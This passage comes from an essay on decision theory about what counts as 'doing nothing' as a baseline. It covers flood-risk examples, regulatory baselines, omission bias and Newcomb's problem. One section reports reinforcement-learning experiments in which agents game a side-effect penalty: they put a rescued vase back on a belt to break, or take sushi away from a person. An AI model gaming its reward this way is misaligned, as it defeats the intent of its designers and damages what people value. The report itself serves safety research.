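The first arises when she knows the effect of an act only as a proportion. Suppose the label on the sandbags states that they cut the risk of flooding by two thirds. The bags cost 500 and a flood costs 10,000, as before, but what the bags are worth now depends on the risk without them:

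| Flood risk without bags | Flood risk with bags | Average saving | Gain after paying for the bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 500 | 0 |
| 3% | 1% | 200 | −300 |

The farmer should stack the bags if the baseline risk is above 7.5 percent and leave them in the shed if it is below. The earlier break-even point of 15 percent assumed that the risk with bags would stay at 10 percent, whereas here it changes in proportion to the risk without them. "Two thirds" correctly describes the effect, but she needs a baseline forecast to convert it into dollars.

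The second situation arises when utility is curved, as it was for Bernoulli's rich man and pauper. Suppose a man whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth faces a 50 percent chance of losing 100 dollars and can buy full insurance for 55. Without insurance he loses 50 dollars on average, so the insurance costs 5 dollars more than his average loss.

If he has 150 dollars, insurance leaves him with 95 for certain. Without it he will have either 150 or 50, and with logarithmic utility that gamble is as good as having the square root of 150 × 50, or about 86.60, for certain, so he should buy the insurance. If he has 10,000 dollars, insurance leaves him with 9,945, while the gamble is as good as having about 9,949.87, so he should keep his money. The two choices are equally good if he has 302.50 dollars.

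The man's existing wealth is common to both options, so it cancels from the dollar amounts, and the insurance costs him 5 on average at every level of wealth. But the proof requires a common term in utility, and the logarithm of his final wealth can't be split into a sum of one part for what he already has and another for what he gains or loses. He therefore can't tell whether to insure if he knows only how each option would change his wealth.

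In the third situation, the agent is looking for an option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Suppose the farmer accepts any flood risk up to 12 percent and acts only if the risk is higher. She owns two barns. Bags would reduce the risk from 20 percent to 12 at the first barn, and from 12 percent to 4 at the second. At each barn, the bags cost 500 and the reduction of 8 percentage points is worth 800, so a farmer who wanted the highest expected value would stack bags at both. The satisficer stacks them only at the first, and she could not make that choice if she knew only that the bags reduce the risk by 8 points.

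At the second barn, she decides to do nothing because her baseline forecast is a 12 percent risk, which she finds acceptable. She never asks what the bags would do. Her decision is a counterexample to the premise that the reason for a choice is always a difference between options, but not to the thesis about choosing to act. At the first barn, where she does act, she needs to know both that a 20 percent risk is too high and that the bags would lower the risk to 12 percent.

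### Idleness as one option among others

Mises would have objected to giving inaction a special place. In a passage reprinted by Mises Daily, he wrote that "to do nothing and to be idle are also action", because they too determine the course of events. In his view, a man who puts up with what he could change acts as much as a man who changes it. This is hard to square with his later claim that a perfectly contented man would not act, since a contented man also leaves alone things that he could change. But if doing nothing is just another option, the baseline forecast is just the forecast for that option, and it is not obvious why every choice should involve it.

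Not every choice is between acting and not acting, so not every choice needs a forecast of what would happen without one's action. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) contrasts somebody who has fallen out of a helicopter with a hiker who reaches a junction. The person in the air will fall whatever she decides, but the hiker's direction depends on her beliefs and desires, which is all the control that decision theory requires. Every decision the hiker can make leads her either left or right. She needs a forecast for each path, and neither is a forecast of what would happen if she did nothing.

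When doing nothing is possible, however, leaving it off the list of options can lead to a worse choice. Schwarz proposes a condition called "Cover", which requires that for anything the agent could bring about by a decision, some option on her list would bring it about. So if the farmer can leave her barn as it is, her list should include that option.

Suppose the baseline risk is 3 percent and the bags would cut it by two thirds. The expected value is −600 if she uses the bags, −450 if she moves goods to the loft, and −300 if she does nothing. If she compares only the bags with the loft, she will choose the loft because it has the higher expected value, but she will be 150 worse off on average than if she had done nothing.

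She also has to describe doing nothing without assuming how it will turn out. Schwarz imagines somebody who finds what is probably a blueberry but might be a poisonous tutsan berry. If that person describes the option as "eat a blueberry", the calculation leaves out the danger of poisoning. A patient who describes his option as "get better without a doctor" makes the same mistake. His option is to stay in bed, and he has to forecast whether he will get better.

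The thesis holds in a narrower form. To have a reason for choosing to act rather than do nothing, an agent needs some belief about how the two results would compare. It may have formed that belief earlier, when it adopted a rule, and the belief may be only about the difference between the results, without a forecast of either. The agent needs to know the baseline level only if something in the problem depends on it, such as a proportional effect, curved utility or a standard of what is acceptable. If doing nothing is impossible, as it is for the hiker, the agent needs to compare two acts instead. A farmer can therefore have a good reason for choosing to stack the bags if she knows only that they will gain her 1,500 on average, but not if she knows only that her barn has a 30 percent chance of flooding.

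## What counts as doing nothing

For the farmer, doing nothing means leaving her sandbags in the shed, but it is harder to say what it means for a driver halfway round a bend. Suppose the driver is travelling at 72 kilometres an hour on a curve with a radius of 200 metres and wonders whether to reach for an open cup of coffee beside her. If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, the car will run more or less straight on and be two metres off its line after about 1.4 seconds. If it means steering as before, she will get round the bend without spilling the coffee.

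If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, the driver's baseline forecast is a crash. If it means continuing to steer, the forecast is an uneventful drive. Reaching for her coffee might spill it, which is a reason not to reach if she would otherwise keep steering, but not if she would otherwise crash and spill it anyway. Von Wright's notion of forbearance does not settle which baseline to use, because a driver who lets go forbears to steer and a driver who keeps steering forbears to let go.

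### Six ways for a driver to do nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean at least six different things:

| Meaning | What the driver does | What happens to the car |
|---|---|---|
| The present state stays frozen | She stays exactly where she is | It remains in the middle of the bend |
| The world runs on without her | She vanishes from her seat | It runs off the outside of the bend |
| Her body stays still | She holds the wheel at its present angle | It follows the bend, then keeps turning and leaves the road where the bend ends |
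| She continues what she was doing | She steers on at 72 | It gets round |
| She follows her usual policy | She slows to 60, as she does here on other days | It gets round more slowly |
| She takes the least committing option | She slows down and stops in the next lay-by | It comes to rest, and she can still go anywhere |

A moving car cannot stay where it is, so the frozen present cannot be a forecast of its future. The second meaning, in which the driver vanishes, depends on when she vanishes. If she vanishes now, the car crashes, but if she had never got in, it would still be in her garage. The least committing option takes more work than continuing to drive, because she has to brake, signal and park.

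When deciding about the coffee, she should compare reaching for the cup with continuing to steer, because that is what she would do if she decided against the coffee. She could also let go of the wheel, which would be a very bad choice, but taking less effort does not make it the right comparison.

### Before and after, with and without

Economists who assess public projects often warn against using present conditions as the baseline. Suppose a farming district harvests 100 units of grain a year. Better seed is already spreading, so the harvest will rise to 110 even if the government doesn't build an irrigation canal. If it does, the harvest will rise to 125. A before-and-after comparison gives a gain of 25, but this includes the 10 units the farmers would have gained without the canal. A with-and-without comparison gives the canal's effect, which is 15, the difference between 125 and 110.

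If the canal costs the equivalent of 20 units of grain, the before-and-after comparison shows a profit of 5 and the with-and-without comparison shows a loss of 5. The before-and-after comparison can also understate the canal's benefit. If salt is building up in the soil, the harvest might fall to 80 without the canal and stay at 100 with it. The before-and-after comparison would then show no gain, even though the canal saves 20 units a year.

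The United States government requires federal agencies to compare the world with and without a new regulation when they estimate its costs and benefits. In Circular A-4, issued in 2003, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to measure a regulation against their best assessment of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action". An agency may forecast that this world will resemble the present, but it should consider reasons it might not, such as changes in the market or in other regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB issued a revised version in November 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text.

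Agencies have not always followed the rule well. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded the analyses behind 72 regulations from 2008 to 2010. One question was whether the agency had described what the world would probably be like without federal intervention, "not just now but in the future". The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Four analyses scored zero because their baseline was unclear or missing, and another 15 scored one, a score that suggests the agency asserted a baseline without evidence.

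Even an agency that forecasts carefully has to decide which action to leave out. Suppose Congress passes a law requiring factories to fit filters, at a cost of 100 million dollars, and the agency that carries it out adds a deadline that costs another 10 million. The regulation costs 110 million compared with the world before the law, but only 10 million compared with a world in which the law stands and the agency adds no deadline. The 2023 draft of the circular, quoted in Whittington's comment on it, calls these starting points the "pre-statutory baseline" and the "post-statutory baseline". The agency cannot repeal the law, so it needs the post-statutory baseline to decide on the deadline, while a voter who wants to know what the whole policy costs needs the pre-statutory one.

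The same question arises in environmental law. Federal agencies in the United States have to compare major projects with a "no action" alternative. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ, 1981) gave the phrase two meanings in guidance it has since withdrawn. For a proposed project such as a dam, no action means that nobody builds the dam. For land that an agency already manages under a plan, it means continuing with that plan, because CEQ considered an alternative with no management at all "a useless academic exercise". Under the second meaning, a forest service that stopped fighting fires would be taking an action.

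### The sushi and the vase

Researchers met the problem again when they tried to stop artificial agents from doing unnecessary damage. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If the reward is for carrying a box across a room, the program may break a vase on the way, since nothing in the reward counts against it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general remedy, which is to subtract a penalty at each step for how far the world has moved from a baseline state:

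total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The number β sets how much the penalty matters. The deviation was measured in several ways. One of these, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. The experiments used three baselines in small grid worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without touching the sushi. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, but agents with a relative-reachability penalty measured from this baseline took it off the belt. Eaten sushi can't be restored, so the meal would have counted as a deviation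 from the starting state, even though the agent had no part in it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and it performed close to optimally under every penalty that used this baseline. But a new fault appeared in a different grid world, where a vase on a belt breaks if it reaches the end and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With some of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

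Putting the vase back gives the agent a higher score. Suppose the agent loses one point for every step on which the vase is safe, because the vase is broken in the baseline. If 15 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase on the floor finishes with 50 − 15 = 35 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after three steps, it finishes with 50 − 3 = 47. The fault depends on the penalty as well as the baseline. Some versions did not penalize changes that the agent could reverse, so lifting the vase led to no penalty that the agent could avoid by putting it back.

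The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, so the starting point moves forward with each step. Once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, and putting it back counts as the deviation. Agents with this baseline saved the vase and left the sushi alone. The comparison also has to include later effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a moving belt is still whole. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared how the actual and baseline states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

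The example of the driver's coffee comes from the end of their paper. On a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent with the stepwise baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but add that this is hard to define without knowing the task. The stepwise baseline does not solve this problem, because it changes when the inaction begins relative to the plain inaction baseline, and the problem is what the agent does while it is inactive.

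Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, take as their baseline the future that would follow if nobody deployed an agent once it became available. People still act in this future, whereas von Wright removed every agent from his. The value of this future, judged by the designer's preferences, is the "baseline value", and an agent that does worse is detrimental. An agent can be detrimental without being catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how bad a result is, Marklund and colleagues add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. The closer an agent's performance comes to that point, the more of the world's existing benefits it has undone.

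This baseline suits a decision about whether to deploy a self-driving car, since it compares a world with the car to a world without it. It is no use for choosing how the car should take a bend once it is on the road.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a baseline for single actions. The paper sets out a kind of insurance for software agents that send emails, pay bills or trade shares. Each action has a "safe default", the action that serves the same purpose while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. The safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for approval. The agent pays a toll equal to the risk of the action minus the risk of its safe default, or nothing if the action is safer.

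Chen requires the contract to fix the safe defaults in advance. Suppose paying an invoice has a risk worth 50 dollars, because the account number may be wrong, and leaving it as a draft has a risk worth 20 dollars, because the payment may be late. The toll is the difference, 30 dollars. If the operator could name "pay without checking the account number" as the default, with a risk worth 80 dollars, the toll would fall to zero even though paying the invoice would be just as risky.

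### Why people prefer not to act

Many people judge harm more leniently if it comes from inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

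A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set a much lower limit, and these participants would accept only about 5 in 10,000 on average. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, and so leave the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000.

Inaction usually keeps things as they are, so people who seem to prefer inaction might instead prefer the present state. Ritov and Baron separated the two preferences in *Status-quo and Omission Biases* (1992) by including cases in which things would change unless somebody acted. They found that people tended to prefer inaction even when it led to change.

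Other researchers, including Connolly and Reb (2003), questioned how general the bias is. In a meta-analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished.

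Ritov and Baron considered the reluctance an error. They thought people were applying a distinction between acts and omissions that is useful elsewhere but irrelevant here. The usual defence is that killing is worse than letting die. This is plausible when a doctor could kill one patient to save two others, because it protects people from being sacrificed for others' benefit. It gives much less support to a parent's reluctance to vaccinate, since the same child bears both risks and the vaccine's is smaller.

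A parent might also expect to feel far more guilt about a death from the vaccine than about a death from flu. That guilt is a real harm, and a decision theorist can include it in the utilities. But a parent who refuses for this reason accepts a greater risk to the child to reduce their own risk of guilt, and many parents would reject that trade if they saw it in those terms. Distrust of the figures is a better reason to refuse. Outside an experiment, nobody guarantees that a new vaccine kills only 6 in 10,000, and a cautious parent may suspect that the true number is higher. That suspicion is a reason to change the action forecast, and the same reasoning applies to doubtful figures about the flu.

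The unclear meaning of "doing nothing" is another problem for the bias. Suppose a school vaccinates every child whose parents do not return a form. Parents now have to act to refuse the vaccine, but the death rates are the same as before. Parents who would refuse the vaccine at a clinic but let the school give it are responding to who has to fill in a form, which doesn't affect whether their child survives.

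### When the choice of baseline changes the decision

An agent that measures all its options against the same baseline and picks the one with the highest expected utility will make the same choice whatever the baseline is, because subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change their order. The farmer would still rank the bags first if she measured every option against this afternoon's dry barn.

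The baseline matters if she considers the bags alone and asks whether using them is better than doing nothing. Compared with this afternoon's dry barn, using them looks like a loss of 1,500, so she might leave them in the shed. She would be wrongly assuming that she can keep the barn dry by doing nothing. The before-and-after comparison rests on the same mistake about the canal.

The baseline also matters if the agent counts losses from it differently from gains. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the harm of a decision in this way. They compare how a person would fare under the decision with how the same person would fare under a chosen default, count any shortfall as harm, and do not let one person's gain offset another's loss. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two new drugs for 100 patients, who fall into four groups of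 25 that she cannot tell apart:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Recovers | Stays ill | Stays ill | Stays ill |
| Old drug | Stays ill | Recovers | Stays ill | Recovers |
| New drug A | Recovers | Stays ill | Recovers | Stays ill |
| New drug B | Stays ill | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill |

Fifty patients recover with either new drug, so counting recoveries gives the doctor no reason to prefer one. If she wants to do the least harm, her choice depends on the default she compares the drugs with. Compared with no treatment, drug A harms nobody and drug B harms the 25 people in group 1, so she should choose A. Compared with the old drug, A harms the 50 people in groups 2 and 4 and B harms only the 25 in group 4, so she should choose B. The definition of harm that Bellot and colleagues use works with either default, so the doctor has to decide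 which one is appropriate. If her patients are already taking the old drug, "no treatment" is hard to justify as the default, since none of them would go untreated if she prescribed nothing new.

When an agent is deciding whether to act, the right baseline is what it would do if it decided against the act. The farmer would leave the bags in the shed, the driver would steer on, and the forest service would keep to its present plan. When the agent is deciding whether to depart from a routine, its usual policy is the better baseline, as when the driver asks whether being late justifies taking the bend at 72 instead of the usual 60. Staying still is the baseline only if the agent would otherwise do that, as someone hiding from a bear might.

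Other questions need different baselines. Finding out whether an agent has done more good than harm overall requires comparing the world with one in which the agent never existed. A contract that charges an agent for risk needs a default that the agent cannot choose, which is why Chen's safe defaults are fixed beforehand. The frozen present is useful for recording how much has changed, and the district's harvest did grow by 25 units. But showing that the canal was responsible for only 15 of those units took a forecast of the harvest without it.

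## Forecasting what an act would change

To forecast what her sandbags would do, a farmer might start with the record of past floods. Imagine a valley where heavy rain comes in half of all years. In a wet year, a barn floods 60 percent of the time without bags and 20 percent of the time with them. In a dry year no barn floods. Farmers there watch the sky, so they lay bags in 90 percent of wet years and only 10 percent of dry ones. A county clerk has 1,000 entries, each for one barn in one year:

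| | Barns with bags | Floods | Barns without bags | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet years | 450 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| Dry years | 50 | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| All years | 500 | 90 (18%) | 500 | 30 (6%) |

Barns with bags flooded three times as often as barns without them, even though bags cut the risk of flooding by two thirds. If, as before, bags cost 500 dollars and a flood costs 10,000, a newcomer who read only the bottom row would conclude that laying bags leaves her 1,700 dollars worse off.

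The bottom row compares barns in different kinds of year. Nine in ten of the barns with bags stood in heavy rain, but only one in ten of those without bags did. A farmer who knows the weather avoids the conflict by reading only the row for that weather. In a wet year, the bags lower her risk from 60 percent to 20, which is worth 3,500 after their cost. In a dry year, she loses 500 by using them. If she must decide before she knows the weather, she should weight each row by one half. Her risk is then 30 percent without bags and 10 percent with them, and using them gains her 1,500 on average.

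Statisticians call the weather a confounder here, because it influences both the act and the outcome. To correct for it by splitting the records into groups, the farmer needs to know what influences what, because the wrong split can hide the bags' effect. If she separated barns whose floors were wet the next morning from barns whose floors were dry, the bags would seem useless in both groups, because they work by keeping the floor dry.

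### Two readings of "if she lays bags"

Evidential decision theorists value an act by the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs it. Richard Jeffrey set out this view in 1965. In symbols:

EU_E(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

P(o | A) is the conditional probability of outcome o given act A. It equals the probability that A and o both happen, divided by the probability that A happens.

Causal decision theorists value an act by what it would bring about. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. They use a formula that Robert Stalnaker had proposed in a letter of 1972:

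EU_C(A) = Σ P(A □→ o) × U(o)

"A □→ o" means the counterfactual "if the agent were to do A, o would happen". The two formulas can give different results because one event can be a sign of another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the second is more likely to land heads too, but the first toss doesn't influence the second.

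The counterfactual formula works only if there is a fact about what each act would lead to. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows how it can otherwise go wrong, using a bet that costs 100 dollars and pays 1 dollar if a coin lands heads. If you took the bet, you would lose either 99 dollars or 100. But if the toss is truly a matter of chance, perhaps neither "you would lose 99" nor "you would lose 100" is true. Each statement then has a probability of zero, and the formula gives this sure loss a value of zero, the same as refusing the bet.

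David Lewis and Brian Skyrms used causal hypotheses instead. For Lewis, each hypothesis K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on her act. It may say only what the chances would be, such as "if you took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half". For Skyrms, K is a full description of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Both used the same formula:

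EU_C(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

The farmer's first table already had this form, with the three river levels as the hypotheses. The value of stacking bags is (0.7 × −500) + (0.2 × −500) + (0.1 × −10,500) = −1,500, as before.

James Joyce doubted that even the chances are always settled. He thought, for example, that there is no fact about how likely an additional child you never had would have been to become a dentist. He and Howard Sobel therefore used a more general formula, which shifts the probability of each possible world to similar worlds in which the agent performs the act. Gallow proves that all these formulas give the same values when there is a fact about what each act would lead to and the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about.

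### Cutting the arrow from the weather

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct influences as arrows. In the valley, one arrow runs from the weather to the bags, another from the weather to flooding, and a third from the bags to flooding. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes this as severing the variable from its usual causes and forcing it to take a certain value. The notation for it is "do". An intervention on the bags deletes the arrow from the weather to the bags and keeps the other two, which changes the calculation:

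P(flood | bags) = P(wet | bags) × 0.2 = 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent

P(flood | do(bags)) = P(wet) × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent

The bags work equally well in both lines, and only the probability of a wet year differs. When we learn that a farmer laid bags, we can infer that she probably saw rain coming. If the county chose barns at random and sent a crew to lay bags at them, we could infer nothing about the weather from the bags. The same two calculations for a barn without bags give 6 percent and 30 percent.

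Some causal decision theorists treat an agent's own choice as an intervention. According to BSPS's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, this means, very roughly, that you bring about your act by means that no other factor under consideration causes. A farmer who lays bags because of dark clouds doesn't meet that condition. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* adds that decision theory should apply to robots too, though almost nobody believes robots have that kind of freedom.

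These objections count against the claim that every choice is an intervention, but not against using the "do" calculation to make a forecast. A farmer who knows she is laying bags because of the weather can still ask what effect the bags would have if somebody laid them regardless of the weather.

### The farmer's bad knee

Evidential decision theorists can also avoid the mistake in the county records. Vassend explains how with an imaginary study that finds more cancer among smokers. Smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. A smoker who relied on the raw correlation would quit for no benefit. If she instead took into account whether she has the gene, smoking would not change her estimate of her cancer risk, so she would have no evidential reason to quit.

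Ellery Eells argued that she may not need a genetic test. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can already learn from her craving whatever she could learn from lighting a cigarette. Philosophers call this the tickle defence.

It works well for the sandbags. Suppose the valley's farmers can't read the sky, but they all have bad knees, which ache in 90 percent of wet years and 10 percent of dry ones. They lay bags exactly when their knees ache. The county records look the same as before, but a farmer who notices her knee can make much better forecasts:

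| | Chance of a wet year | Flood risk without bags | Flood risk with bags | Gain from bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee aches | 90% | 54% | 18% | 3,100 |
| Knee does not ache | 10% | 6% | 2% | −100 |

The records contain the 18 percent from the first row and the 6 percent from the second. They omit the 54 percent and the 2 percent, because each farmer lays sandbags if and only if her knee aches. The farmers are all making the right decision, yet their records make sandbags look harmful. An evidential decision theorist whose knee aches will compare 54 percent with 18 percent and lay the bags.

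But suppose the ache is too faint for her to notice, and she only finds herself inclined to reach for the bags. Her reaching for them is then her only evidence of rain. The evidential formula gives an 18 percent risk if she lays them and 6 percent if she doesn't, so if she follows it, she will leave them in the shed. The causal formula gives 10 percent if she lays them and 30 percent if she doesn't, so if she follows that one, she will lay them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis and John Pollock objected that decision theory should give good advice to people who do not know their own motives, and that evidential decision theory may not.

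Vassend objects on different grounds that in evidential decision theory, an act can never be the best one if the agent does not think it influences the desired outcome. Suppose the farmer's only alternative to leaving her barn alone is digging a trench, which would raise the flood risk from 30 percent to 50. She would naturally say that doing nothing is best because it leaves the risk as it is. But if she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will dig, her overall probability of a flood is 32 percent (0.9 × 30 percent plus 0.1 × 50 percent). Given that she does nothing, this falls to 30 percent, so in evidential terms doing nothing lowers the risk.

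The same is true of any set of acts. The overall probability of an outcome is an average over everything the agent might do, so if one act leaves it unchanged, the others can't all be worse. The evidential formula still correctly ranks doing nothing above digging. Vassend accepts that the verdict can be right, but he wants a theory that also explains why it is right. An evidential decision theorist may reply that her theory is only meant to rank acts. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but the 32 percent can't serve as a baseline forecast because it is a plain prediction that, like the insurer's 12 percent, already includes what the farmer expects to do.

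### A million dollars in a closed box

Robert Nozick published the most famous case of disagreement in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing 1,000 dollars. Somebody has already predicted your choice. They put a million dollars in the closed box if they predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if they predicted you would take both. You know all this when you choose.

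| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about people who take one box, and equally often about people who take both, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. The evidential values are:

One box: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

Both boxes: (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

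An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that was right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

For a causal decision theorist, the choice cannot affect a prediction that somebody has already made. If p is the probability that the million is in the box, the causal values are:

One box: 1,000,000 × p

Both boxes: (1,000,000 × p) + 1,000

Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is. At a p of 0.5, for example, the values are 500,000 and 501,000.

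The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up much richer. If 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, about 990 of the first group become millionaires, but only about 10 of the second. On this argument, an agent who wants money should make the choice that most of the millionaires made.

The best argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. Imagine a friend can see through the back of that box. If she sees a million dollars, she will hope you take both boxes. If she sees nothing, she will hope so even more, since the $1,000 is all you can get. You know she would want you to take both either way, so you don't need to ask her what she sees.

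Causal decision theorists reply to the first argument that the predictor rewards irrational people. Those who took both boxes got little because one box was empty, and they would have got nothing by taking only that box. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a causal decision theorist can recommend that people become the kind who take one box, if they can do so before the prediction. She is then advising them to develop a disposition to do something she considers irrational. This is odd but consistent, because the disposition influences the prediction and the later choice does not.

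Dummett's chief, who keeps dancing after the lion hunt is over, has the same kind of reason as someone who takes one box, since his dancing is good news about a hunt it can no longer affect. Most people find his dancing more foolish than taking one box, but the million dollars may influence their judgement. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute. In most everyday decisions, such as whether to study for an exam, the two theories give the same advice.

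The causal forecasts are the right ones for an agent who wants to know what difference her act would make. The gap of 979,000 between the two evidential values mostly reflects the difference between people who find a full box and people who find an empty one. It is like the gap between 18 and 6 percent in the county records. Evidential decision theorists may agree with this and still deny that a reason for choosing an act has to be a difference the act would make.

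Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, proposes a compromise. An act can give you news about how good things already are and about how much the act itself would improve them. Gallow recommends ignoring the first kind of news and using the second. Taking one box is good news of the first kind only, because the second box adds 1,000 dollars either way. For a farmer who doesn't notice her aching knee, reaching for the bags gives both kinds. It is bad news about the weather, but also news that the bags are worth 3,100 rather than 1,500.

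### The second rock

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactuals rather than causes should guide choice, and that "counterfactual decision theory" is different from causal decision theory and better than it. Gallow reports three kinds of example from Hedden's paper and responds to each.

In the first kind, an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. For example, you want a window broken and don't care how, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the result you want, but the window would break anyway, so you have no reason to spend the energy. Hedden accepted that existing causal theories imply this, but he objected that they depart from their own guiding idea, which is to do what is likely to cause good results.

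Gallow replies that the word "cause" covers two relations. One holds between particular events, as when your throw causes the window to break. The other, influence, holds when your choice affects whether something happens. He thinks the first matters for blame and the second for control. If you throw, you owe somebody a new window, even though you had no control over whether it broke. Apart from a few lapses in wording, the founders of causal decision theory wrote about influence and control. The distinction also explains why the second gunman would be to blame for a death that he could not affect by holding his fire.

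Hedden's second kind of example concerns people who care about the act itself. You enjoy walking, and you also hope for cake rather than jelly at dinner, but the cook has already prepared one or the other. A walk does not cause itself, so Hedden thought a causal theory would ignore the walk's value. Gallow answers that an outcome in Lewis's formula includes the act. Suppose a walk followed by cake is worth 4, either one alone is worth 2, and neither is worth 0. If cake and jelly are equally likely, walking has a value of (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 2) = 3 and staying at home has a value of (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0) = 1, so the difference is 2, the value of the walk.

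The third kind involves bets about determinism. Bet A costs 10 dollars and bet B costs 1, and each pays 11 if the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that you take A. Hedden argues that a causal theorist must prefer B, because the laws and the initial state are beyond your control and B is 9 dollars better whatever they are. But nobody can take B and win, and Gallow replies that this impossible outcome can't make B better. He adds that Lewis allowed only hypotheses compatible with every option.

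Gallow is right that this is mostly a dispute about a name, since Hedden's preferred formula is the one Gibbard and Harper used. The word "causal" also rules out a reading that "counterfactual" alone would allow. If you took both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000, you could say, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be a millionaire," or, "If I had taken one box, it would still have been empty." Both sound natural. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except your choice and what it influences.

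### What two separate forecasts leave out

To calculate her expected gain, the farmer needs only the chance of a flood without bags and the chance with them. If Y_A is the value of what would happen under option A, and Y_B the value of what would happen under option B:

E(Y_A − Y_B) = E(Y_A) − E(Y_B)

This equation holds however the two results are related. But 30 percent without bags and 10 percent with them are compatible with very different stories about individual nights. In her table of river levels, bags never caused a flood. Suppose instead that rainwater from the yard normally drains out through the barn doors, and that on some nights the bags would trap it inside:

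| | Bags only keep water out | Bags sometimes trap water |
|---|---|---|
| Barn floods either way | 10% | 0% |
| Barn floods only without bags | 20% | 30% |
| Barn floods only with bags | 0% | 10% |
| Barn stays dry either way | 70% | 60% |

Each of these two columns is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of results. In both, the barn floods 30 percent of the time without bags and 10 percent of the time with them, so the farmer gains 1,500 on average by using them.

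If she lays the bags and the barn floods, then in the first column it would have flooded anyway, and she has lost only the 500 she spent on bags. In the second column it would have stayed dry without them, so laying them has cost her 10,500. Her regret is the amount by which the other option would have left her better off. If she lays the bags, her average regret is 400 in the first column (0.8 × 500) and 1,350 in the second (0.6 × 500 plus 0.1 × 10,500). If she leaves them in the shed, it is 1,900 in the first column and 2,850 in the second.

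She needs the joint distribution to work out any of these four numbers. But average regret is 1,500 lower with bags in both columns, so a farmer who only wants to minimise average regret can still go by her separate forecasts. A farmer who dreads having flooded her own barn can't rely on them, because the risk of that is zero in the first column and 10 percent in the second.

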